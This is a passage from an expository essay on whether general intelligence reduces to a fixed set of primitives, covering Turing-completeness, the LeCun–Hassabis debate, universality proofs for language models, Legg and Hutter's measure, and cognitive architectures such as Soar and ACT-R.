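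Neither reason is conclusive. Turing's human computer had an unlimited supply of paper, so the universality belonged to the person and the paper together. Someone who works through a hundred steps of Rule 110 has done only what a machine with a small fixed memory could do. Rule and Piantadosi say they mean more than following rules. They claim that people can devise, run and analyse essentially any computation. The variety of programs people have written is good evidence that this ability is wide-ranging, but no finite number of programs can show that it has no limit.

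Rule and Piantadosi also mention an argument that minds are at most Turing-complete. A brain can be in only a finite number of states, so a Turing machine could in theory simulate it. But a device with a fixed number of states cannot be Turing-complete in the strict sense. For example, it cannot check whether the brackets match in expressions of every length, because with enough open brackets it runs out of states for counting them. A laptop and a brain without paper are both devices of this kind, so they are Turing-complete only if we imagine them with unlimited memory.

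Rule and Piantadosi accept that real minds have tight limits, and they use those limits to explain how people learn. For example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time cannot express a concept that takes six primitives. If it first groups the primitives into two named chunks of three, it can express the same concept with two symbols. What such a mind can express therefore depends on the chunks it has learned, which a tester who checked only for the primitives would miss. Two systems with the same primitives and the same memory could have very different abilities because one had learned better chunks.

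The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2025) argues from neuroscience, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, that the brain's representations and computations are not digital, and that this rules out Fodor's theory that thought runs on something like a computer's code. If he is right, a Turing machine might still be able to simulate the brain, but the brain's own basic operations would not be discrete steps on symbols. Universality proofs are about such steps, so we could learn little from them about what a list of human primitives should contain.

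### Whether general intelligence is all-or-nothing

Some AI alignment researchers go further and think that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, just as a system either is or is not Turing-complete. They begin with people, who seem able to represent any mathematical object and to treat many objects as one, as when a driver thinks of thousands of cars as traffic. Pen and paper extend this ability when memory runs out. They then argue that any capable agent needs the same ability. The world is too large for an agent inside it to store in full, so the agent has to rely on abstractions, and it cannot know in advance which ones it will need. An agent restricted to certain kinds of abstraction would eventually meet something it could not model. They conclude that there is only one kind of general capability and that humans have it.

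On this view, general intelligence is a way of planning that can use any model the mind constructs. It requires the ability to construct any model, but it is not the same as Turing-completeness. The basis would be very short, with one item for building models and one for planning with them. Testing for general intelligence would still not be easy. People who hold this view accept that a system might acquire it but devote few resources to it, and would then behave much like a system that worked entirely by learned habits.

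Critics reply that the comparison with Turing-completeness is evidence against a sudden jump to general intelligence. The threshold for Turing-completeness is very low, and computers passed it decades ago. Programmers have since combined computers with planning algorithms in many ways, including approximations to theoretical agents that consider every possible model, and nothing like a sudden jump to general competence followed. Critics also say that most of the differences we notice between minds come from resources such as memory and speed, which vary by degrees. One reply is that a small, smooth improvement in one quantity can look like a leap in another. It compares intelligence to the sum of the series a + ar + ar² + …, which equals a/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1. The sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1.

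The step from people to all capable agents is also weak. An agent needs only good enough models of the situations it meets, and it may never meet one that requires an arbitrary mathematical object. Animals survive with much less. Even for people, the evidence is only that we have understood a great deal, and we would have trouble noticing what we cannot conceive.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the number of possible tasks

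In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that the term is "complete BS". He thinks there is a great deal we cannot notice, and he argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers both sides of the exchange.

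LeCun has long supported his view by counting. Consider questions whose input is n binary digits and whose answer is yes or no. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. For two inputs that gives 16 functions, and for three it gives 256. For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 possible inputs and so 2^1,048,576 functions. Now take a system that a million bits can fully describe. There are at most 2^1,000,000 such systems, so they can cover at most

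2^1,000,000 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^−48,576

of the functions, or roughly one in 10^14,623. LeCun's own example is the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, n is a million, and the share that any brain could cover is too small to imagine.

The calculation is correct, but it applies to every finite system and treats all functions as equally important. Almost all functions follow no pattern, so the shortest description of one is roughly the table of its answers. Functions that people might care about are usually far simpler. For example, checking whether a list of 20 binary digits contains an odd number of 1s takes 19 XORs, or 76 NAND gates. For n = 20, a system with about 5% more memory could store the table for any function, so the tiny fraction does not mean that the system is far too small. However, the table doubles with each extra input, and at n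 = 300 it would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. No physical system can learn arbitrary functions of that size, so anything that learns from rich input has to rely on patterns.

Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it has to learn, but he thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. By "general" he meant that the system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". LeCun had pointed out that people are bad at chess because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis replied that it was remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

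LeCun and three colleagues answered in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), denying that they had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and take Hassabis to mean by general intelligence the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say that humans have neither. They think it far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and that it would make little difference if they were, because finite memory, time and attention limit people to a sliver of the possible problems. They say that the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whom they call the strongest human player in history, is good only by human standards, since writing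 a program that beats him is not particularly difficult.

Much of this dispute is about which tasks should count. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post replying to LeCun, argues that his denial of general intelligence works only if the standard is every possible problem. It uses "universality" for competence at all of them and "generality" for the capacity to become competent in new domains by learning. LeCun's argument matters little if AGI is defined as human breadth and level, because a machine would then need only the abilities that humans have, whether or not anyone calls them general. His view might even help someone who wants a fixed list, since it is more plausible that a finite basis covers the limited range of tasks a specialized mind can do. But the basis might then be a long list of specialized parts shaped by evolution.

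Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and could also do things humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, partly because testing it would require an ever-growing set of benchmarks. Measuring speed of adaptation avoids an endless list of skills, but the tester still has to choose the new tasks, as with Wang's rate of improvement.

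### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Both sides of this argument appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search algorithms in 1997. Suppose an algorithm looks for the best point in a finite space by trying m different points and recording the value d found at each. For any two such algorithms, a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

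where the sum runs over every possible function f that could assign values to the points. Averaged over all functions, no algorithm finds good values more often than any other, and a clever search does no better than a random one.

A small case illustrates a parallel result for learning. There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two binary inputs. A learner has seen the answers for three of the four possible input pairs and has to predict the answer for the fourth. Two of the 16 functions agree with the three known answers, and they give opposite answers for the fourth pair. If both functions are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time.

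The result depends on treating all functions as equally likely. If the world favours functions with simple rules, for example, a learner that expects simple rules will do better than others. One algorithm can therefore outperform another across every kind of problem that people actually meet. The theorem allows for a broad learner, but not for one that makes no assumptions and still does better than chance on average, so a list of primitives for learning has to include some built-in expectations about the world.

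Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that an AI able to do every computable task is not feasible. They also put the argument in terms of energy, saying that a system that spreads a finite amount over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a separate argument, and it assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. A system that learns arithmetic once can use it in accounting, cooking and physics, and people who believe in cognitive primitives expect this sort of reuse.

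### Why universality fails as a test of AGI

Turing-completeness would be a poor test for AGI, though a literal reading of Hassabis's phrase about Turing machines might suggest it. The test is exact, and there is no harder version to move on to. But a program that applies Rule 110 to a growing row of cells passes it, and that program is only a few lines long. The interpreter for an ordinary programming language, which reads a program and carries out its instructions, also passes. Neither could hold a conversation or do anything else useful until someone wrote a program for it.

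The definition of Turing-completeness allows unlimited time, so it ignores speed. A universal machine could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation of the game, but there are so many that no physical computer could finish. The definition also requires unlimited memory. No brain or computer has that, so a strict test would fail them all and could not separate generally intelligent systems from others. If testers instead ask only whether a system would be Turing-complete with unlimited memory, nearly every programmable device passes.

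A universal machine also does not have to learn or choose its own program. Suppose a 1,000-bit program would solve some problem. A machine could look for it by trying every program in order of length, but there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, programs of that length. Some will run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of those in advance, so the machine would have to alternate among many candidates instead of waiting for each to finish. People find useful procedures without anything like this search. Much of what we call intelligence is the ability to find a good program quickly, and two Turing-complete systems can differ greatly in this ability.

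Turing-completeness shows that a system's operations are sufficient for computing, but not whether the system will combine them as new tasks require. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later based a theory of intelligence on universal symbol systems, and they also had to explain how such a system searches for solutions.

### Proofs that language models are universal

Researchers have proved that language models are Turing-complete, but this settles little about what real models can do. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Pérez and colleagues gave the first proof that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), their proof assumed that the numbers inside the network have unlimited precision, that the network receives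 numerical labels for the positions of tokens, and that when it looks back at earlier text, it takes information only from the best match. The precision assumption is especially important because a number with unlimited digits can store a Turing machine's whole tape, while real models round their numbers to a fixed number of bits.

Cui and colleagues found a similar gap in many of the published proofs. Some let the precision grow with the length of the input, and others let the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, grow instead. These proofs are therefore about a family of larger and larger models, just as adding longer numbers takes a family of larger and larger circuits. But a company releases a single model with a fixed window and fixed precision. To find out what such a model can compute, Cui and colleagues study it as part of a system that also includes a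 rule for choosing the next token and a context manager, the part of the harness that decides what text the model sees at each step.

The same model then has very different computational power depending on the context manager. Some coding tools replace old text with a short summary when the window is full. The system then has a workspace of constant size, however long it runs, so it cannot check matching brackets in expressions of every length. Another method treats the text as a queue. The model reads from the front, adds one token at the back and drops one from the front, which gives it a workspace as long as the input. If the context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete because Python is, even if the model produces only nonsense.

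Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved that a real language model of fixed size is computationally universal. They used a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that reads the symbols at the front of a string, adds symbols to the back according to a rule, and deletes from the front. They converted a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols into a Lag system with 1,857 rules and an alphabet of 249 symbols. A language model that can apply all 1,857 rules without error can run any program by applying them repeatedly.

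An automated trial-and-error search found a prompt that made Meta's Llama 4 apply every rule correctly. Lewandowski and colleagues fixed the random seeds and always took the model's most likely token, so that its behaviour would be exactly repeatable. They also kept the text on a string of unlimited length outside the model and let the model add more than one token at a step. Only 14 of the rules add two symbols instead of one, but without them the string could never grow, which would limit the system's working space to the length of its input.

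They then repeated the proof with untrained neural networks. They left each network's random weights unchanged and trained a separate code that translated the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, which differed between types of network, they found codes that let the random network carry out all 1,857 rules. They conclude that training makes a language model easier to program, because people can ask for the computation they want in ordinary language, but is not the source of its computational power.

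Lewandowski and colleagues infer that when trained models fail at planning or logic, the cause cannot be an inherent computational limit, and that the users have failed to find the right prompt. This is true in a weak sense. If a computer can reason, then some input would make a universal machine reason, but that input might have to contain the entire reasoning program. For anyone who wants to know whether a system is intelligent, failing to plan when asked is still a failure. The experiment with random networks shows the difference between universality and intelligence, because those networks are universal and nobody would call them intelligent.

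*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete, because it cannot carry out certain procedures, such as arithmetic, on numbers of every length. But an agent that combines such transformers with a memory module and simple tools is Turing-complete. A tester therefore has to say whether an AGI claim is about the model alone or the model together with its memory and tools.

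### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also covers everything computable, but it scores how well an agent performs. It sums the agent's expected reward (between 0 and 1) across all computable environments, weighting each by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. An interpreter that waits for instructions would score badly because it does nothing to earn rewards. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, since the unequal weights favor agents that expect simple patterns.

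Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K. If a program could compute K for any input, you could write a short program that goes through all possible descriptions in order and prints the first whose K is greater than a million. That program would itself be a description of what it printed, and it would be far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding the score would also take infinite time in each of infinitely many environments, which is why Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, call the formula a measure or definition and not a test.

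The complicated environments together contribute very little to the sum, however, because with a suitable programming language the weights add up to no more than 1. So for any margin of error, a finite set of environments is enough to measure an agent's universal intelligence to within that margin. But no general procedure can find such a set for every margin. The set would have to include all the sufficiently simple environments, so a short program could use the procedure to pick out an environment outside the set, which would be too complex for any short program to describe.

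An agent can get a high score without being strong in every environment, which weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' objection that the definition is infeasible because no agent with finite resources could be strong in so many. A more serious difficulty is that K depends on the programming language. For any two Turing-complete languages, the length of the shortest program differs by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. If that constant is 100 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100. The choice between two languages that can express the same computations can therefore change how agents rank, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either language.

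Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a more practical test that still scores tasks by complexity. It starts with very simple environments, chosen because they separate strong agents from weak ones, and makes them more complex and faster as the subject succeeds. The tester can stop at any time, but the result becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The score depends on the complexity and speed of the environments the subject can handle. The test is meant to suit humans, animals and machines, which all do the same tasks through different interfaces.

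Researchers tested a prototype on people and on some standard learning programs, and the people did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. Possible reasons they gave include that its patterns were too simple, that it included no social behaviour, and that it did not adjust to the subject as the original design required.

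## Cognitive architectures: general intelligence from fixed mechanisms

A universal machine can run any program, but it still has to find the program a problem needs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1976) tried to explain how it could do this in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, which described a universal machine that works on symbols and solves problems by search. Later researchers developed the idea into cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a theory, usually a running program, of the fixed mechanisms of a mind, as distinct from the knowledge they work on.

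### Symbols and search

Newell and Simon called their machine a physical symbol system. Its symbols are physical patterns, such as marks on paper or voltages in a chip, and it joins them into larger structures called expressions. Its processes create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. Programs are therefore expressions, so one program can rewrite another.

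According to Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary", they meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient", that any physical symbol system of sufficient size can be organized further to show general intelligence. Their standard for "general" was the scope of human action. A system meets it if it can behave in a way that suits its goals and the circumstances in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

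Newell and Simon compared the physical symbol system hypothesis to the theory that all living things consist of cells. Biologists know from that theory what to look for, but they need further research to learn about the many kinds of cell. Newell and Simon also denied that any single elementary thing explains intelligence.

Newell and Simon's account of search filled in some of the missing organization. A system solves a problem by generating symbol structures and changing them until one is a solution. Because it cannot try everything, it needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. They had already built a program that worked this way, the General Problem Solver. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) describes how the program looked for a difference between its current position and its goal, then applied an operation to reduce that difference. Newell and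 Simon used it to simulate an engineering student working on logic problems.

In 1980 Newell described a small example of a symbol system. It has a memory, an input, an output, a control unit that carries out programs, and ten operators:

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Assign | Makes one symbol designate the same thing as another |
| Copy | Makes a new copy of an expression |
| Write | Puts symbols at chosen places in an expression |
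| Read | Gets the symbol at a chosen place in an expression |
| Do | Carries out a series of steps in order |
| Exit-if | Leaves the series if the last result matches a given expression |
| Continue-if | Goes on with the series only if the last result matches |
| Quote | Treats an expression as data instead of carrying it out |
| Behave | Acts on the outside world as an expression specifies |
| Input | Takes in information from outside |

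To reverse the digits 5, 8, 2, a program could copy the list, read the first digit of the original, write it in the third place of the copy, and do the same for the other digits. UCSD's *Reading guide* to the paper notes that Newell showed that his example is equivalent to a universal machine. The ten operators are therefore enough for universal computation, but intelligence does not require these ten, since far smaller universal systems exist.

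The strength of Newell and Simon's hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. They meant it to say much more than that a universal computer could be intelligent. But if the 0s and 1s in a computer's circuits are symbols, every general-purpose computer is a symbol system, and sufficiency follows almost automatically from universality, as the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out. If symbols have to be patterns that stand for things, as words do, a neural network that learned to be intelligent without them would refute the claim that symbols are necessary. Language models are the obvious candidates, but researchers disagree about whether the patterns inside them stand for things in this sense.

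The physical symbol system hypothesis would be of little use to a tester even if it were true. An ordinary laptop is close to being a physical symbol system, but it isn't generally intelligent, because nobody has organized it to be. The later architectures are attempts to specify that organization.

### Soar adds two numbers

Newell built one of these architectures, Soar, with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s. Soar represents a problem as a state and uses the word "operator" for anything that changes the state, such as moving a chess piece or adding two numbers. Its knowledge takes the form of if-then rules. Suppose it has to add 4 and 3, and has rules for counting but no rule that gives the sum:

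1. **Proposal.** One of the rules proposes the operator "add 4 and 3".
2. **Selection.** Soar selects it, because no other operator is available. If there were rivals, further rules would supply preferences among them.
3. **Impasse.** Soar can't apply the operator, because none of its rules gives the result. It has reached an impasse, which is a point where its knowledge does not determine what to do next.
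4. **Subgoal.** Soar automatically creates a substate, which contains a description of the impasse and a link to the original problem. The same cycle begins again inside it. Rules propose counting up three times from 4 or four times from 3, and a preference rule favours starting from the larger number. Soar counts 5, 6, 7.
5. **Learning.** Soar returns 7 to the original state and removes the substate. It also stores a new rule: if the operator is to add 4 and 3, the result is 7. Next time there will be no impasse.

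The last step is called chunking. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995), which describes a Soar system that people could teach by instruction, explains that chunking summarizes the work done in a subgoal and runs all the time, so Soar learns as it works. Soar also reaches an impasse when operators tie or preferences conflict, according to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026). An impasse inside a subgoal produces another subgoal, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) notes that in theory this nesting can go on indefinitely.

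A single cycle and a single response to missing knowledge thus cover planning, calculation and choosing between options. In the early versions, chunking was also the only way Soar learned. Its developers later added learning from rewards and separate memories for facts and for past events, because the original mechanisms were not enough for what they wanted Soar to do.

### The same sum in ACT-R

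ACT-R, whose modules communicate through buffers, has a much smaller workspace than Soar. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) points out that Soar does not limit the number of elements in working memory, whereas ACT-R can use only what is in its buffers, each of which holds one small structure.

To add 4 and 3, ACT-R starts with a goal buffer that contains the task, the two numbers and an empty place for the answer. It compares the buffers with all its rules at once, but only one rule can fire at a time. If several fit, it usually fires the one with the best record of succeeding quickly, though random noise sometimes makes it choose another. The first rule to fire starts a memory search for a fact about adding 4 and 3, which puts "4 + 3 = 7" in the retrieval buffer. A second rule copies the 7 into the goal, and a third makes the speech module say "seven". Each firing takes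 about 50 milliseconds, and retrieving the fact takes additional time that depends on how active the fact is.

A fact's activation is higher if the model has used it often and recently. Leaving out the effects of context and noise, the usual formula is

A = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + … + tₙ^−0.5)

where each t is the number of seconds since one of the n occasions on which the model used the fact. Suppose it used "4 + 3 = 7" 100, 400 and 2,500 seconds ago. The sum in brackets is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17, so A is about −1.77. One more use 25 seconds ago would add 0.2, which raises A to about −0.99. Retrieval time is proportional to e^−A, or 1 divided by the sum, so the extra use cuts the time by more than half.

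If activation is too low, retrieval fails, and other rules can work out the answer by counting, using facts such as "after 4 comes 5". The completed sum then becomes a fact in memory. With practice, ACT-R can also merge the rule that starts the retrieval with the rule that uses the fact. The new rule produces 7 from "4 + 3" without retrieving the fact, much like the rule Soar stores after counting.

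Soar and ACT-R give the same answer and both improve with practice, but they have different fixed mechanisms. Only more detailed evidence, such as the time people take and the errors they make, could favour one of them as a theory of the human mind. That evidence would not rule out either one as a design for an intelligent machine.

### Breaking rules into smaller steps

ACT-R's rules are too task-specific to be primitives that can be reused anywhere. A rule that begins an addition cannot begin a multiplication, because it applies only if the task is "add". In 2013, Niels Taatgen, a cognitive scientist at the University of Groningen, proposed that such rules consist of smaller steps, which he called PRIMs, short for "primitive information processing elements". A PRIM compares two pieces of information or copies one from one place to another, whatever the information is about.

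The rule that asks memory for 4 + 3 might break down into four PRIMs. One checks that the task is "add", one checks that the place for the answer is empty, and two copy the numbers into the request to memory. A multiplication rule needs the same four steps with a different word in the first check. Learning joins PRIMs that often occur together into larger units, and other tasks can use these units because they are not specific to addition.

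The set of PRIMs is finite if the architecture has a fixed number of slots for information. With 20 slots, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible copies from one slot to another. A check can require the contents of two slots to be the same or different, so the 190 pairs of slots give another 380 PRIMs. The full list of 760 would be short enough to write out. Few other psychological theories come so close to stating a complete basis.

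Taatgen tested the theory on transfer, the extent to which practising one task improves performance on another. He first used data from a 1985 experiment by Mark Singley and John Anderson, in which typists spent six days learning text editors. Some used one or two line editors, which change text a line at a time, before moving to a screen editor. Skill with one line editor transferred almost completely to the other and also helped considerably with the screen editor, even though the commands were different. Singley and Anderson had explained transfer by counting the rules that two tasks share. Taatgen's model fitted the amount of transfer better, because two different rules can still share most of their steps. The fit improved similarly on Renée Elio's 1986 data, in which people learned multi-step calculations and then others that shared some of the same steps.

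Taatgen also modelled two studies in which training seemed to help with quite different tasks. Julia Karbach and Jutta Kray gave children aged 8 to 10 and adults aged 18 to 26 and 62 to 76 four sessions of practice at switching between tasks. All three groups improved on other tests of mental control. Jason Chein and Alexandra Morrison gave people four weeks of working memory training, and they then did better on the Stroop task, which requires naming the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word. In Taatgen's models, the training builds general units for preparing in advance, which the new task can then use.

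The text-editor and arithmetic results are good evidence that people reuse parts of skills that are smaller than whole rules. The studies of mental control are weaker evidence, because Taatgen fitted his models to known results and the effects may not be reliable. A 2016 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme covered 87 publications and found no convincing evidence that working-memory training improves abilities such as reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group also received some training. It did not cover the Stroop task.

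PRIMs would also be very hard to test one at a time. No one can follow an instruction to copy one item from one mental slot to another and do nothing else, because understanding the instruction already takes many such steps. The evidence for PRIMs comes from patterns across whole tasks. So a theory can support the existence premise with a short, exact list of primitives, while the measurement premise fails for every item on the list.

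### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, one of ACT-R's developers, published a list of what the main architectures had in common. They drew on Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's later architecture, Sigma, which is designed to produce many abilities from very few general mechanisms. They first called the result a standard model of the mind, but it is now usually called the Common Model of Cognition.

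The standard model of the mind has five components: perception, motor control, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and a long-term memory for procedures. In each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, procedural memory selects a single action. All the contents of both long-term memories can be learned, and the system learns them as a by-product of acting. It has no component for reasoning, planning or language, because these are supposed to come from long sequences of cycles. Google DeepMind's list of faculties treats reasoning as a building block and planning as part of one, so the two short lists contain different kinds of things.

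The Common Model leaves out emotion, mental imagery and metacognition because the field had not agreed on them. For the same reason, it does not settle whether memory for events is separate from memory for facts. The omission of an ability is therefore not evidence that general intelligence can do without it.

The agreement is also less independent than it looks, because all three authors took their doctorates at Carnegie Mellon, where Newell worked, and two of them had built Soar with him. There is some outside evidence for the Common Model, however. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, describes a 2021 study in which Andrea Stocco and colleagues used the model to predict how functional circuits in the brain connect. It predicted these connections more accurately than standard neuroscience models did, although nobody had turned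 it into a working program. This supports the Common Model as an outline of the human mind, but does not show that a machine with the same five components would be generally intelligent.

### The Newell test

Newell also listed, in 1980 and again in 1990, what a complete theory of the mind would have to explain. In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere combined the two lists into twelve criteria, which they called the Newell test. They applied it to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, a family of theories in which networks of simple units learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Today's language models descend from connectionism.

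| Criterion | ACT-R | Classical connectionism |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Better | Mixed |
| Performance at human speed | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Use of vast knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
| Coping with a changing world | Better | Mixed |
| Integration of knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
| Natural language | Worse | Better |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
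| Development from childhood | Worse | Better |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Realization in the brain | Worse | Best |

The grades compare a theory's results on one criterion with its results on the others, so they don't show which theory did better on a given criterion. Anderson and Lebiere had planned to give ACT-R letter grades. When reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory, they decided that it made no sense to grade their own theory competitively against another. Each theory therefore received one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", regardless of its overall quality. The test identifies where a theory needs work and has no passing score.

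The criteria are requirements that a mind must meet, and some of them do not describe abilities. The last three concern how a mind develops, how it evolved and how a brain could implement it, which would be irrelevant to most claims about AGI. Anderson and Lebiere could not find a satisfactory measure for development or evolution. For the first criterion, they asked whether a theory was computationally universal but also failed in the ways that people do, because no human can execute every program perfectly.

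Anderson and Lebiere rewrote one of Newell's criteria to make it fair. Newell had required the use of "symbols and abstractions", but they thought he had confused a mechanism with what it achieves. They asked instead whether a theory could explain how people combine different pieces of knowledge in inference, analogy and metaphor. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that any existing computational theory could explain this. ACT-R had models of all three, but Anderson and Lebiere described them as small demonstrations and graded the theory "mixed".

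Some of Anderson and Lebiere's 2003 judgements about connectionism no longer hold, for reasons that matter to the argument about fixed lists. They rated it poorly on vast knowledge, partly because new learning in a network could overwrite old learning. Later neural networks have been trained on more text than any person could read. Language was one of connectionism's stronger criteria, but they still thought its models were far from ready to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Both judgements reflected what networks had been trained to do by then, as well as the limits of the approach.

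In *Strong CogSci* (2015), Lebiere and seven colleagues used Newell's criteria to design a test for AI. They preferred to observe the abilities working together in a single open-ended environment, the building game Minecraft, rather than test each criterion separately. An AI agent would construct objects there, alone or with people and other agents. Testers would measure its speed and accuracy, how much instruction it needed and how well it handled new kinds of problem. Lebiere and colleagues warned against tests that reward large amounts of stored knowledge without requiring the system to learn, and against fixed sets of questions, which they thought favoured brute force.

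### Mechanisms without knowledge

These architectures have few mechanisms, and most of what a system can do comes from knowledge that people write for it or that it learns. When Soar added 4 and 3, the architecture supplied the cycle, the impasse and the new rule, while a programmer supplied the knowledge of how to count, the idea that counting can solve an addition, and the preference for starting from the larger number. With all its mechanisms but no rules, Soar would propose no operator, reach an impasse, create a substate, find no applicable rule there either, and continue in the same way without doing anything useful.

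Simon's view of the mind strengthens this objection. According to Augusto, Simon thought that thinking beings have only a few built-in characteristics that limit how they adapt to problems, and that they learn everything else. If so, there may be a short list of mechanisms, but checking a system for them would reveal little about what it can do. For example, a newborn and an ordinary adult have roughly the same architecture, but only the adult meets the definition of AGI.

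Rosenbloom's 2025 comparison is the clearest reply from an architecture researcher, and it begins by accepting much of the objection. He calls the knowledge, skills and adjustable numbers that sit on top of an architecture "variable content", and he calls the architecture and its content together a "system". A comprehensive architecture has all the mechanisms that general intelligence requires. A comprehensive system also has all the content it needs to perform intelligently across at least the range of human activities. AGI in the sense of human breadth and level is therefore a comprehensive system, but a list of mechanisms can test only for a comprehensive architecture.

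An architecture alone can still support some predictions. Rosenbloom compares an architecture to the fixed form of Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², and its content to the values of the masses and the distance. Without knowing those values, we can predict that attraction increases with mass and decreases with distance. Similarly, ACT-R's architecture implies that it needs at least about a tenth of a second to press a button in response to something it sees, and that it takes longer to do an addition and a multiplication together than to do either one alone. Adding knowledge cannot remove these limits. They make ACT-R a better theory of people, but a machine without them would be no less intelligent.

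Rosenbloom argues that cognitive architectures such as Soar have more of the mechanisms needed for general intelligence than language models do, including deliberate reasoning and learning during use, but that the systems built with them cover only narrow sets of tasks. Language models cover an enormous range of tasks because they learn from so much data, but their design lacks some of these mechanisms. He also thinks that each cognitive architecture is incomplete in its own way, and that this is a main reason researchers have had almost no success in developing useful benchmarks for the field. Language models can easily share benchmarks because they are all broad enough to attempt the same tasks. His comparison is qualitative, and he helped design two of the architectures, Soar and Sigma, so his judgement that architectures have the better mechanisms may be biased.

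Part of that judgement looks out of date. Rosenbloom allowed language models only limited forms of deliberate reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 makes it hard to argue that the system as a whole lacks reasoning, even if the network has no separate mechanism for it. His point about learning during use holds up better, since Astra does not retain what it learns after a session ends.

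Another reply is that a good architecture acquires its own content. Taatgen and Anderson built an ACT-R model that learned the English past tense, without correction, from words at roughly the frequencies children hear. At first it could recall a verb's past tense or copy the pattern of another verb. It then formed the general "-ed" rule, overused it as children do, and gradually learned the exceptions. The model acquired most of its competence, but its designers supplied the two starting strategies.

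Laird and Newell showed in the 1980s that Soar, given only a little knowledge about a task, could produce many general search strategies without a separate program for each. Other researchers have worked on systems that learn a variety of tasks from human instruction. Rosenbloom concedes, however, that hand-written content is partly a sign that an architecture's ability to learn is incomplete. If an architecture had every mechanism of general intelligence, its builders could leave it to learn most of its knowledge.

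Learning is therefore the mechanism most worth testing. A system that learns broadly may become generally intelligent later even if it lacks some knowledge today, while one that has all the other mechanisms but learns slowly or narrowly will remain dependent on its programmers. Confirming that a system has a learning mechanism, as Soar does, would not show that it learns broadly. Testers would have to give it many unfamiliar things to learn, and they would again need to decide which things and how many.

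### Architectures built around language models

If cognitive architectures have the mechanisms and language models have the content, combining them is an obvious step. Researchers had already begun to do this when *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) traced many of the practical weaknesses of language models to gaps in their cognitive architecture. Goertzel compared the models of that year with a standard model of the human mind and argued that improving them step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI, though they could be important parts of a larger system. Some of the weaknesses he listed, such as limited multi-step reasoning, have since shrunk greatly, but this doesn't refute him, because developers have also added tools, memory and control software around the models, roughly as he recommended.

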